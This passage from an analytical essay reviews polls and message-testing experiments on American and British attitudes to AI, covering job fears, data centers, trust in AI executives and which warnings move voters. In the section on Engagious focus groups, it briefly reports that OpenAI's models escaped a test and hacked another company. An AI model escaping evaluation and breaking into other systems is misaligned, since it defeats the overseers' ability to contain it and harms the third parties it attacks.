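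The high figure in May looks like another effect of wording. YouGov's answers that month added up to 100 percent with nobody unsure. Three weeks later it asked a similar question, and the answers in YouGov (2026) left room for people who didn't know. The share of independents who said "too fast" dropped from 69 to 59 percent, though AI development had not slowed.

Americans also preferred safety to speed before the industry's leaders began asking for a slowdown. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully and 2 in 10 favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Even allowing for the different wording, support for caution had not grown.

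The demand was already there in January, so Huang can't easily blame it on Amodei's September essay, and those who believe in a duty to warn can't claim to have created it in September. The warnings may have given the idea more standing, since voters who thought AI was moving too fast could now say that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with them.

### Jobs, power bills and other reasons for the dislike

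Americans came to expect more job losses from AI at about the same time as their opinion of it worsened. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose 14 points, from 56 to 70 percent, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points. The share expecting job losses also rose in Gallup's polling, from 73 to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026, and in Pew's, from 64 to 71 percent between 2024 and 2026. In Renbarger's review, jobs were by far the biggest fear.

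Fear for jobs may come partly from the warnings, since some of them were about jobs. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work came out a month after Quinnipiac's first poll. People could have learned to fear for jobs from him, from news of layoffs, or from watching software take over part of their own work.

Quinnipiac also found that 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. People who expect job losses but feel safe at work probably got that expectation from somewhere else, such as the news. The share of workers worried about their own jobs was up from 21 percent in 2025, though, so experience at work may be starting to shape opinion too.

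Voters do not seem to be simply following the experts, because they are more pessimistic about jobs. Renbarger cites a comparison in which 64 percent of Americans but only 39 percent of AI specialists expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The specialists were conference presenters rather than chief executives, who get far more attention. Altman and Amodei's softer forecasts in May do not seem to have reassured many people. A month later, 71 percent of Americans still told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs.

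Data centers are a separate source of hostility. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent of Americans opposed building one in their community and 24 percent were in favor. Offered three possible reasons, 72 percent of the opponents picked electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. An Associated Press poll in September found that about 60 percent supported limits on new data centers, according to Common Dreams.

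These numbers also depend on the pollster. In February, Politico found that most voters were undecided or slightly positive about data centers coming to their area. A month later, Quinnipiac found lopsided opposition. Many people had probably not thought about the issue, and their answers depended on how each pollster asked the question. Opinion may also have hardened in between, but not by that much in a few weeks.

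Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argued that fear of extinction and hostility to data centers are separate sources of opposition. This seems right, since people can resent higher power bills without having heard of superintelligence. According to Axios, Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in projects that communities stopped or stalled in the second quarter of 2025, more than a year before Coxon's posts.

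Some voters worry more about electricity costs than about jobs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a winter poll in which 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about losing jobs. Jobs come well ahead in Renbarger's ranking. The order seems to depend on which other concerns are listed, so we can't tell from either poll whether electricity costs or jobs did more to make AI unpopular.

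Other complaints have little to do with either. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63 percent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13 percent thought it helps, a worse result than the 56 to 21 split on job creation. Parents and grandparents worry about children, and in a survey cited by Axios, 90 percent of women over 50 were concerned about the lack of national standards to protect kids from AI. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent in a year. That rise is nearly as large as the one on the daily life question, though the industry's apocalyptic warnings hardly mention education.

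Distrust of the rich is harder to measure, but opinion of AI differs by income. In April 2025, 59 percent of Americans in households earning less than $50,000 a year told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives, while 60 percent of those in households earning more than $200,000 expected more good than harm. Both groups can read the same warnings from chief executives, so the warnings alone would not produce such a gap. Richer people may expect to share in the gains. By September, 74 percent of all Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

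General dislike of the technology industry does not fully explain AI's unpopularity. Gallup found at the end of 2025 that 59 percent of Americans still viewed the computer industry at least somewhat positively, down from 75 percent in 2017. AI was much less popular than the industry.

People sometimes hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots try to exterminate humanity, because "people relate to that". A pollster asking about jobs would count him as worried, and one asking about extinction might well do the same.

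### The gap between China and the United States

Huang has complained that Americans distrust AI more than the Chinese do, and polls support his claim. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 84 percent of people in China were excited about products that use AI, compared with 38 percent in the United States, and 64 percent of Americans said AI made them nervous. Huang blames pessimistic messages, and Chinese companies do seem less inclined than American ones to warn that their products might kill everyone.

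Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's annual AI Index, gave Renbarger a different explanation. She said that people in China trust their politicians to protect them as the technology spreads. In the United States, 31 percent of people were confident that their government could regulate AI, the lowest share in the survey. If she is right, a cheerful message from Amodei or Altman would not close the gap, because Americans would still doubt that their government could protect them.

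The two countries also differ in many other ways, such as how fast people's incomes have risen and how freely they answer pollsters. The results from Europe and Canada make Huang's explanation look less complete. People there hear less from American chief executives than Americans do, yet in Politico's survey support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 percent across the six countries, with the United States at 48 percent.

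## Whether voters trust the people who give the warnings

Voters can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. In the poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had no trust in them at all, and only 3 percent had a lot. At least 47 percent of Americans (73 plus 74, minus 100) must therefore hold both views.

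These answers are consistent because trust can mean several things. A voter might think that Amodei understands the technology and is honest about his fears, yet expect him to put Anthropic's profits first when it matters. For that voter, distrust makes the warning more frightening. If a factory owner admits that his plant could explode, the neighbors will probably believe him, since he had reason to keep quiet, but they won't want him to inspect his own boilers. Critics who see the warnings as advertising would reply that AI executives, unlike the factory owner, gain from talking about the danger, and a voter who agrees has less reason to believe the warnings.

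People can take a warning about AI seriously without trusting the person who gives it to manage the risk, as responses to Elon Musk show. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 American adults answering questions aloud in March and April. It quoted Musk's statements that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. The warning made an impression on many, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it. A sizable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited than most to manage it.

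Slingshot also read out Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, but attributed it only to "an AI executive". Forty-eight percent responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. A forecast can evidently upset people who don't know who made it, let alone trust him.

### Trust in AI's leaders and companies

There is no earlier figure to compare with Quinnipiac's 74 percent. Its March 2026 release on AI reported no question about the leaders of AI companies. The closest question it repeated was whether businesses do enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The share who said they do not was 73 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) and 76 percent in March 2026, which is hardly a change.

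Pew Research Center's *Key finding* (2026) reports that Americans surveyed in November had less confidence in technology leaders than in any other group Pew asked about. In August, CNBC published a poll in which more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted each of nine executives to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (TechSpot and Wilkins, 2026) reported the results, and the table shows how many people expressed at least some trust in each executive.

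| Pollster | 2026 | Whom or what the question was about | At least some trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | March | Leaders who say AI will benefit everyone | 36% |
| Blue Rose Research | March | Leaders who say AI will not cause widespread job losses | 26% |
| Gallup | May | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| CNBC, in TechSpot | August | Altman, to act responsibly on AI (ages 18 to 34) | 31% |
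| CNBC, in TechSpot | August | Amodei, to act responsibly on AI (ages 18 to 34) | 24% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | November | Technology leaders, to act in the public's best interests | 33% |

Pew's figure is higher than Quinnipiac's, but Pew asked about technology leaders in general, so the difference does not mean trust recovered in the autumn. All seven figures fall between about a quarter and just over a third, a narrow range for such different questions.

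The CNBC poll also allows a rough comparison between warners and optimists. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was the most trusted at 35 percent, followed by Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at about 30. Huang, who has spent the year denouncing doomers, was just ahead of Google's Sundar Pichai at 26 percent and Amodei at 24. With about 1,000 respondents, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. But if the warnings were the main reason for the distrust, Huang should have done much better than Amodei. Karp was the most distrusted, by 81 percent of young people, followed by the investor Peter Thiel at 79 percent.

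Some of this distrust is shallow. The trust and distrust figures for Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg each add up to 100 percent, so the poll apparently gave no option to people who had never heard of an executive. In April, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31 percent of Americans were not familiar with him and another 24 percent were neither favorable nor unfavorable. In a January survey for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44 percent had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18 percent for Zuckerberg. Amodei is probably less well known than either. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a study by the polling company Morning Consult, found that 73 percent of Americans had no view on whether to trust Anthropic. So a voter who hears that "Dario Amodei says AI is dangerous" may be hearing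 a warning from an executive they don't know.

In the same report, Americans seem to trust AI products more than the industry behind them. Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. When it asked about ten AI brands by name in April, including Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, average net trust was 8.5. When it asked in May whether people trusted "AI companies" to use AI responsibly, net trust was minus 14. Net trust in AI companies was much higher among people earning at least $100,000 (11) than among those earning less than $50,000 (minus 22).

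AI companies were not at the bottom of that list, though. News organizations, which report the warnings, scored minus 22, and the federal government, which would have to act on them, scored minus 28, so voters who doubt Amodei have few trusted institutions to turn to instead.

### Why reassurance does worse

In March, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 people how much they trusted two reassuring statements by "leaders in government and the technology industry". Fifty-six percent distrusted the claim that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Sixty-seven percent distrusted the claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses, including 32 percent who distrusted it completely. The question grouped politicians with executives, so we can't tell which people doubted more. The results may still help explain why Altman and Amodei's softer job forecasts in May had so little visible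 effect, because most Americans were already inclined to disbelieve that kind of message in March.

The factory owner's neighbors would make the same distinction, because he would say "the plant is perfectly safe" whether or not it was true. In a CBS News poll, large majorities thought that AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought that medical and scientific progress was one of the reasons. Doubt about the promises extends beyond the United States. In the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

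Warnings from AI leaders have not given their companies a reputation for honesty. In May, Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with. Thirteen percent agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 12 percent that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Thirty-three percent agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". By then the extinction statement was three years old, and Amodei had been forecasting mass job losses for a year. Respondents may have been thinking of other companies, such as Meta, or other risks, such as fake images and misuse of personal data. They may also have noticed that the companies kept releasing products despite their leaders' warnings.

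The September warnings do not seem to have persuaded people that the companies were dealing with the problem. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The Future of Life Institute had asked in 2025 who should determine the development of the most advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations.

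### The Engagious dial tests

Polls measure how much people trust AI's leaders, but not whether a warning works better or worse with a leader's name attached. The closest thing to a test with real political messages comes from Engagious, a focus group company. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message to show how they feel about it. Researchers can then see which sentences worked and ask the group why.

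Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, meant to help build a case for rules on AI. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants saw the idea of catastrophe as conjecture or fearmongering.

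While Engagious was rewriting the script, the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became public. For the second round, it replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" among both conservatives and liberals. Participants began to mention films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This seems to have helped in this case, because Engagious acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction before showing that part of it had happened.

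The script that worked best began with problems people already recognized, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It moved on to the break-in and only then turned to the future, including the possibility that AI might threaten humans on its own. It ended with specific measures, including government testing, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar problems would make the script credible enough to introduce catastrophe, but it had not foreseen that people would also need a real example.

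Participants in the first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they did not need to believe the executives to want rules. In the second round, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would face no limits if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favored a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

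Engagious also tested an optimistic script against the case for rules, and it did poorly. Participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a booming economy, or that AI would solve its own energy problem. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This fits Blue Rose's finding that people distrust comforting claims. But the script's writers were looking for the best argument for rules, and an AI company would presumably have written a better script.

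The tests have other serious limits. Engagious reports no group sizes, dial scores or control group, and focus groups are usually far too small to show how many voters would react the same way. One forceful participant can also sway a group. Engagious' *The 2025 Deciders* describes the firm's business as testing and refining messages for companies and issue campaigns. That work makes it good at improving a script but gives it no particular reason to prove the script wrong. Still, the finding that the executives' warnings failed with conservatives is easier to believe because it counted against Engagious' own first draft.

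Several things besides the messenger changed between the rounds. The new script described an event instead of a forecast, acknowledged the science-fiction comparison, and argued that AI is dehumanizing rather than that it makes people dumber. There had also been two or three weeks of news about the break-in. Conservatives may have rejected the first script because they distrusted Musk, Altman and Amodei, or because three executives being worried is weak evidence, whoever they are.

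Other polling shows that Republicans trust the AI industry more than Democrats do, which counts against the idea that conservatives simply distrusted it. In Laughlin's figures for April 2026, average net trust in AI brands was about 18 among Republicans and 7.4 among Democrats. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. So the side that trusted AI companies more was less persuaded by their leaders' warnings. Conservatives who trust AI companies may do so because they expect AI to be beneficial, and they have also heard Trump dismiss the fears. Liberals were already more worried, and the executives were telling them something they partly believed.

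### The same message from different people

To measure a messenger effect (how much it matters who delivers a message), researchers have to keep the message the same and change only its named source. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans, though the subject was AI's effect on the environment rather than apocalyptic warnings. They randomly assigned people to read about either the environmental benefits or the harms, and attributed each text to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing.

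Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from minus 100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The text about costs lowered the average by 30.4 points when it came from the news and by 28.4 when it came from a scientist. The text about benefits raised it by 20.7 and 20.4 points, respectively. The ratings therefore depended heavily on the text's content and hardly on its source. Of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger made a statistically reliable difference to only one, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. Chance alone would produce about one such result among so many.

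Brodeur and colleagues also found that the bad news affected opinions on other subjects. People who read about energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general, although the text was about the environment. The good news had no such effect, which would make it hard to offset a warning with an equal amount of optimism.

But a chief executive is a very different messenger from a scientist or a journalist. Neither of them was selling AI, and even the news version reported scientists' findings. Someone who reads that AI could kill everybody, and then sees that the speaker's company is about to sell shares, has a reason for suspicion that nobody in this experiment had. The Existential Risk Observatory's early surveys also found that people changed their estimates more when they trusted the outlet, but this evidence is weaker than a randomized result because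 people chose which outlets to trust.

The experiment still makes it less plausible that the messenger explains the Engagious result. If changing the name usually matters little and changing the content matters a lot, the break-in story probably did better mainly because it described something that had happened, and less because it left out Musk, Altman and Amodei. A direct test would give thousands of people the same warning, attributed at random to Amodei, a university scientist, an engineer who had resigned, or nobody.

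### Whether the warnings lowered trust

The experiments on warnings have mostly not measured trust in the speakers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic dangers, and their views of AI shifted substantially. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society, but not trust in AI companies or their leaders.

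Warnings can lower trust in a product. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that answer health questions, people who saw information about the risks rated their trust at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 among those who did not. This moderate drop is sensible if the chatbot makes mistakes. But it is a drop in trust in the chatbot, and people can trust a chatbot's medical advice less while thinking better of a company that warned them about it.

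The order of events is therefore the best evidence on the effect of the leaders' warnings. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) describes young people's hostility to AI as the continuation of a decade of falling trust in technology and social media companies. That decline began years before ChatGPT and the extinction statement.

Trust grew for a while as the warnings continued. Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually from 2023 to reach 31 percent in 2025, then fell to 27 percent in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Morning Consult's average for AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, even though Amodei made his forecast about entry-level jobs in May. Laughlin connects the later fall with bad headlines in late 2025 about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects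 on privacy and mental health. This is a guess based on timing, but the timing fits those stories much better than it fits the warnings.

Among adults under 30, the share who told Gallup they had at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent in one year, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. Warnings about entry-level jobs may have contributed, since they concerned this age group. Trust also fell among Republicans, from 41 to 35 percent, though they remained the most trusting party.

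All of these figures predate September 2026. Nobody seems to have asked the same question about AI's leaders shortly before and after Coxon's posts, so a drop in trust that month could have gone unrecorded. Trust was already low, and Axios reported that the AI labs were worried about the public's dislike of AI before the Anthropic insiders spoke out. The doom messages probably did some damage among young people, but most of those they reached already distrusted the speakers.

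Americans sometimes come to think better of an AI company, and in the clearest case the company had given something up. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Most people surveyed in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, but both Democrats and Republicans praised Anthropic's refusal. A 62-year-old woman from Ohio said, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody."

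## Which messages about AI move people to act or to change their vote

People can easily tell a pollster that they fear AI without acting on that fear. Campaigners and candidates want them to sign a petition, write to a representative or vote for someone they would not otherwise have chosen. Between January 2025 and March 2026, researchers in the United States and Britain used three main kinds of test to find out which messages lead people to take these steps.

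In a forced-choice test, people see several messages and pick the one they think is most likely to move them. This ranks the messages but assumes that people know what would move them. A randomized trial avoids that assumption by giving people different messages and comparing their stated or demonstrated willingness to act. An advertising experiment works the same way but ends by asking about voting.

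### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

Trippenbach and colleagues, who think that psychological barriers stop people from engaging with extinction, ran a forced-choice test for the Seismic Foundation on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

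Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), makes participants choose between messages because people who rate them one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks.

It also gets a lot of data from a modest sample. The 1,063 participants answered 15,945 questions in total. Each question showed four messages, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by its number of showings. The table applies this to four invented messages.

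| Invented message | Showings | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely liked | 3,540 | 1,200 | 500 | +20% |
| Divisive | 3,540 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| Ignored | 3,540 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| Widely disliked | 3,540 | 500 | 1,300 | −23% |

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to sign, and one will rank first even if none would persuade anyone to act. The test can therefore show that one message beats another, but not that either works. A message that half the audience loves and half hates also scores about the same as one that nobody notices, though a campaign looking for volunteers would much prefer the first.

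Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored most consistently, so their wording mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

The ranking of themes varied somewhat between groups. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, and Trump's voters were among the most receptive to messages about weapons. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's summary that it was last "across all demographics" is therefore a little too strong, though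 the youngest group was a small part of the sample, so its ranking is rough.

Three messages is a small sample for a theme. One mental health message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Different sentences about extinction might also have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how it was presented.

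In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, which complicates the researchers' advice. Participants often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone could therefore find a message about jobs the most compelling and respond by taking a course rather than signing a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people most likely to act. In their earlier survey of five countries, people had placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and a statistical method sorted them into 20 groups. The researchers singled out two groups that vote, protest or sign petitions more than most. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" like AI and use it a lot, but they are twice as likely as the average person to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. The "World Guardians" are older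 and better off, feel fairly safe at work and worry about future generations, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation. A message about losing your job would suit the Urbanites much better than the Guardians.

### The British trial

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a proposal to donors on the website Manifund, it described a "mobilization gap" in which majorities worry about AI and want more rules, but few people do anything. It registered its plan in advance, then ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026.

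The trial covered 11 arguments about AI's harms, including surveillance, biased algorithms, lost jobs and human extinction. The Lab measured how willing people were to act after reading about a harm, and indexed the results so that the strongest argument, environmental damage, scored 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The Lab gave the same order for the environment, jobs and extinction in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, and added that jobs are the harm people mention most unprompted.

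An index like this shows the order of the arguments better than the size of the gaps between them. If the best argument had raised willingness to act by only two points and the worst by a quarter of a point, they would still score about 100 and 14. If the Lab divided people evenly among the eleven arguments, only about 315 people read each one, so arguments with adjacent ranks could easily swap places in another trial.

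The Lab also asked participants to sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. Signatures are better evidence than statements about what people might do. But the total covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which argument produced the signatures, and signing a petition at the end of a survey takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

Messages about extinction came last in both the trial and the American test. The two used different methods in different countries, and the groups behind them have different interests. The Seismic Foundation wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, while the Lab has done much of its work on climate campaigns, and its founder worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The low score for extinction is therefore the most reliable result from these tests.

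They agree less about which issue comes first. None of the Seismic test's 18 messages was about the environment, so that issue could not have come first there. Jobs came first among the Americans but well behind the environment among the British, perhaps because the countries, the wording or the methods differed. The focus groups' view that a job is a private responsibility might also explain the gap, since people who hold it could find a message about jobs the most compelling but be less moved to act by it, and the Lab asked about action.

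### Anger, and somewhere to take it

Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is a problem for apocalyptic warnings, which mostly aim to frighten. People were also more willing to act on harms that are happening now and affect others they feel responsible for.

The Lab randomly assigned arguments but not emotions, so it cannot be sure that anger caused the willingness to act. People who already dislike the technology industry may be both angrier and readier to sign. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than a million social media posts that linked to real petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the petitions spread, but it did not always bring more signatures.

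Seeing AI as a threat does not lead directly to action either. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, the Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But few people know what they could do about autonomous weapons, whereas a data center is a specific project in a known location. Truthout notes that each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and approval from elected officials, and that opponents can fight it at every stage. Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centers.

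Residents can campaign against a data center planned for their town, but it is hard to think of anything they could do there about superintelligence. In 2021 Meta proposed a data center in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Opponents put up posters, organized a petition and occupied the council building's public hall, but the council approved the project anyway. Meanwhile, their allies in The Hague had noticed that the state owned part of the land, and both chambers of parliament urged ministers to use it as leverage. Truthout counts the outcome as one of the clearest victories against a data center so far.

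The environment may therefore score high partly because people can easily imagine acting on it. Truthout also cites a 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked why, people most often mentioned water, energy, land, noise and pollution, along with the community's lack of consent.

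Blocking a data center does not make AI models safer, however. This matters to Trippenbach and colleagues, who see everyday harms as a way to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They hope anger about teenagers' suicides, for example, will lead to required testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later apply to far more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They admit a campaign could instead stop at something like parental controls for chatbots. The British trial adds to that concern, because the harm that moved people most leads to demands about land and water.

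### From a survey answer to real behavior

Campaigners have tested messages about climate change for much longer than messages about AI. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by between one and four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between parties, which suggests that campaigners may not find one message that works for Republicans and another for Democrats.

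People are also poor judges of what will persuade them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomized trial with Extinction Rebellion UK, in which Facebook advertisements for local climate events reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The messages that moved people were different from the ones they had said would move them. This weakens the Seismic test, which relied on such judgments, more than the British trial, which compared people who had read about different harms.

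Nobody has run a comparable field trial on AI messages. Researchers could send different emails about AI to random groups of voters and count how many in each group write to their representative. Until someone does this, the rankings are best treated as predictions about behavior, and the climate results suggest the real effects would be small.

### Advertisements that raised support for Democrats

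Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 to estimate how much watching each one increased support for Democrats. The videos were made in the style of social media posts and influencers' clips. Those with a populist message about AI, siding with ordinary people against the companies that profit from it, increased support more than videos on other topics.

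This is the best evidence that a message about AI can win votes, but it does not show which part of the message wins them. The firm's sample advertisement spends a few lines on coming job losses and then presents an "American Stability Plan", paid for by corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. The plan would guarantee a new job to anyone AI replaces, protect their income up to $250,000 a year, give their family health care without premiums and let them keep their home. A voter could like the health care and hardly think about AI, which would explain how advertisements about an issue that ranks 29th out of 39 could be so effective.

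The individual promises were popular in the firm's surveys. Asked how the government should protect people from losing jobs to AI, 54 percent wanted it to create good jobs and 17 percent to give people money directly. Fifty-five percent thought technology companies should be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates, and 24 percent thought the companies should be free to make as much profit as the market allows. To pay for a program, 49 percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27 percent a tax on people with more than $50 million.

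About as many Trump voters as Harris voters favored the tax on AI companies, 50 percent to 47. Such agreement is unusual for a tax and may be one reason the advertisements worked. Blue Rose's answer choices were rather one-sided, as ITIF complained, but that would not explain why the two groups agreed.

Blue Rose could randomly choose who watched a video, but that doesn't isolate the effect of the topic, because videos about AI probably also had different speakers, scripts and production from videos about, say, immigration. Some of the AI videos' advantage could come from those differences, or from novelty, since voters had heard far fewer political ads about AI than about the cost of living. The novelty would wear off as more candidates used the same message.

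ITIF's more serious objection is to the advertisement's claim that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It calls the figure false, accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation", and concludes that the firm was running a campaign tool "wearing a white lab coat".

ITIF is right about the number. The advertisement does not identify who made the projection, which goes far beyond even Amodei's forecast. But an experiment can accurately measure how many votes a false claim wins, so the objection is mainly to the advertisement's ethics, not the measurement. The finding also covers all the populist videos about AI. Blue Rose published this script only as an example, and other videos may have done well without the claim.

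The false number makes the result less useful as a guide to a real campaign, where opponents, reporters and fact-checkers would attack the claim. Nobody did that in the survey. A candidate with a more defensible number might win fewer votes. Testing three versions of the advertisement, with the 75 percent claim, a smaller figure or no figure, would show how much the exaggeration adds. It still would not settle how much apocalyptic framing helps, because the script also warns of "mass unemployment, foreclosures, and chaos" and mixes these warnings with blame and remedies.

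### Blame and remedies in Britain

British voters also responded to messages that combined blame with a remedy. For Diffusion's *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025, with extra respondents from ethnic minorities and from constituencies won by less than three percentage points. Participants listened to five policy messages and continuously rated their persuasiveness from 0 to 100. Engagious used a similar dial method with its American focus groups, but the British survey was much larger.

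The strongest messages named who was responsible, described a tangible consequence and proposed a clear remedy. Messages about protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers scored between 71 and 76. Hopeful messages that named no one responsible and had no concrete plan also did well while people were listening. But when participants thought about these messages afterward, the ratings fell sharply and split along party lines, so a candidate who relied on first reactions would choose the wrong message.

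Dial scores share a weakness with the Seismic test, since people may rate a message as persuasive without changing their own minds. Still, the collapse in scores once people reflected suggests that the effect of a cheerful speech about AI's benefits would fade quickly, even if the audience enjoyed it.

Diffusion also asked voters whether they preferred AI regulation described as reining in billionaires' power over technology or in more pro-business terms. Even most supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, preferred the version about billionaires. Only that version appealed to supporters of both Reform and the left-wing Greens, the two parties gaining most from Labour's decline. A woman in a focus group, asked who would gain from AI, said, "Not us. Just the billionaires." Sixty-eight percent of the public thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations,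 and 10 percent thought it would mainly benefit the working or middle class.

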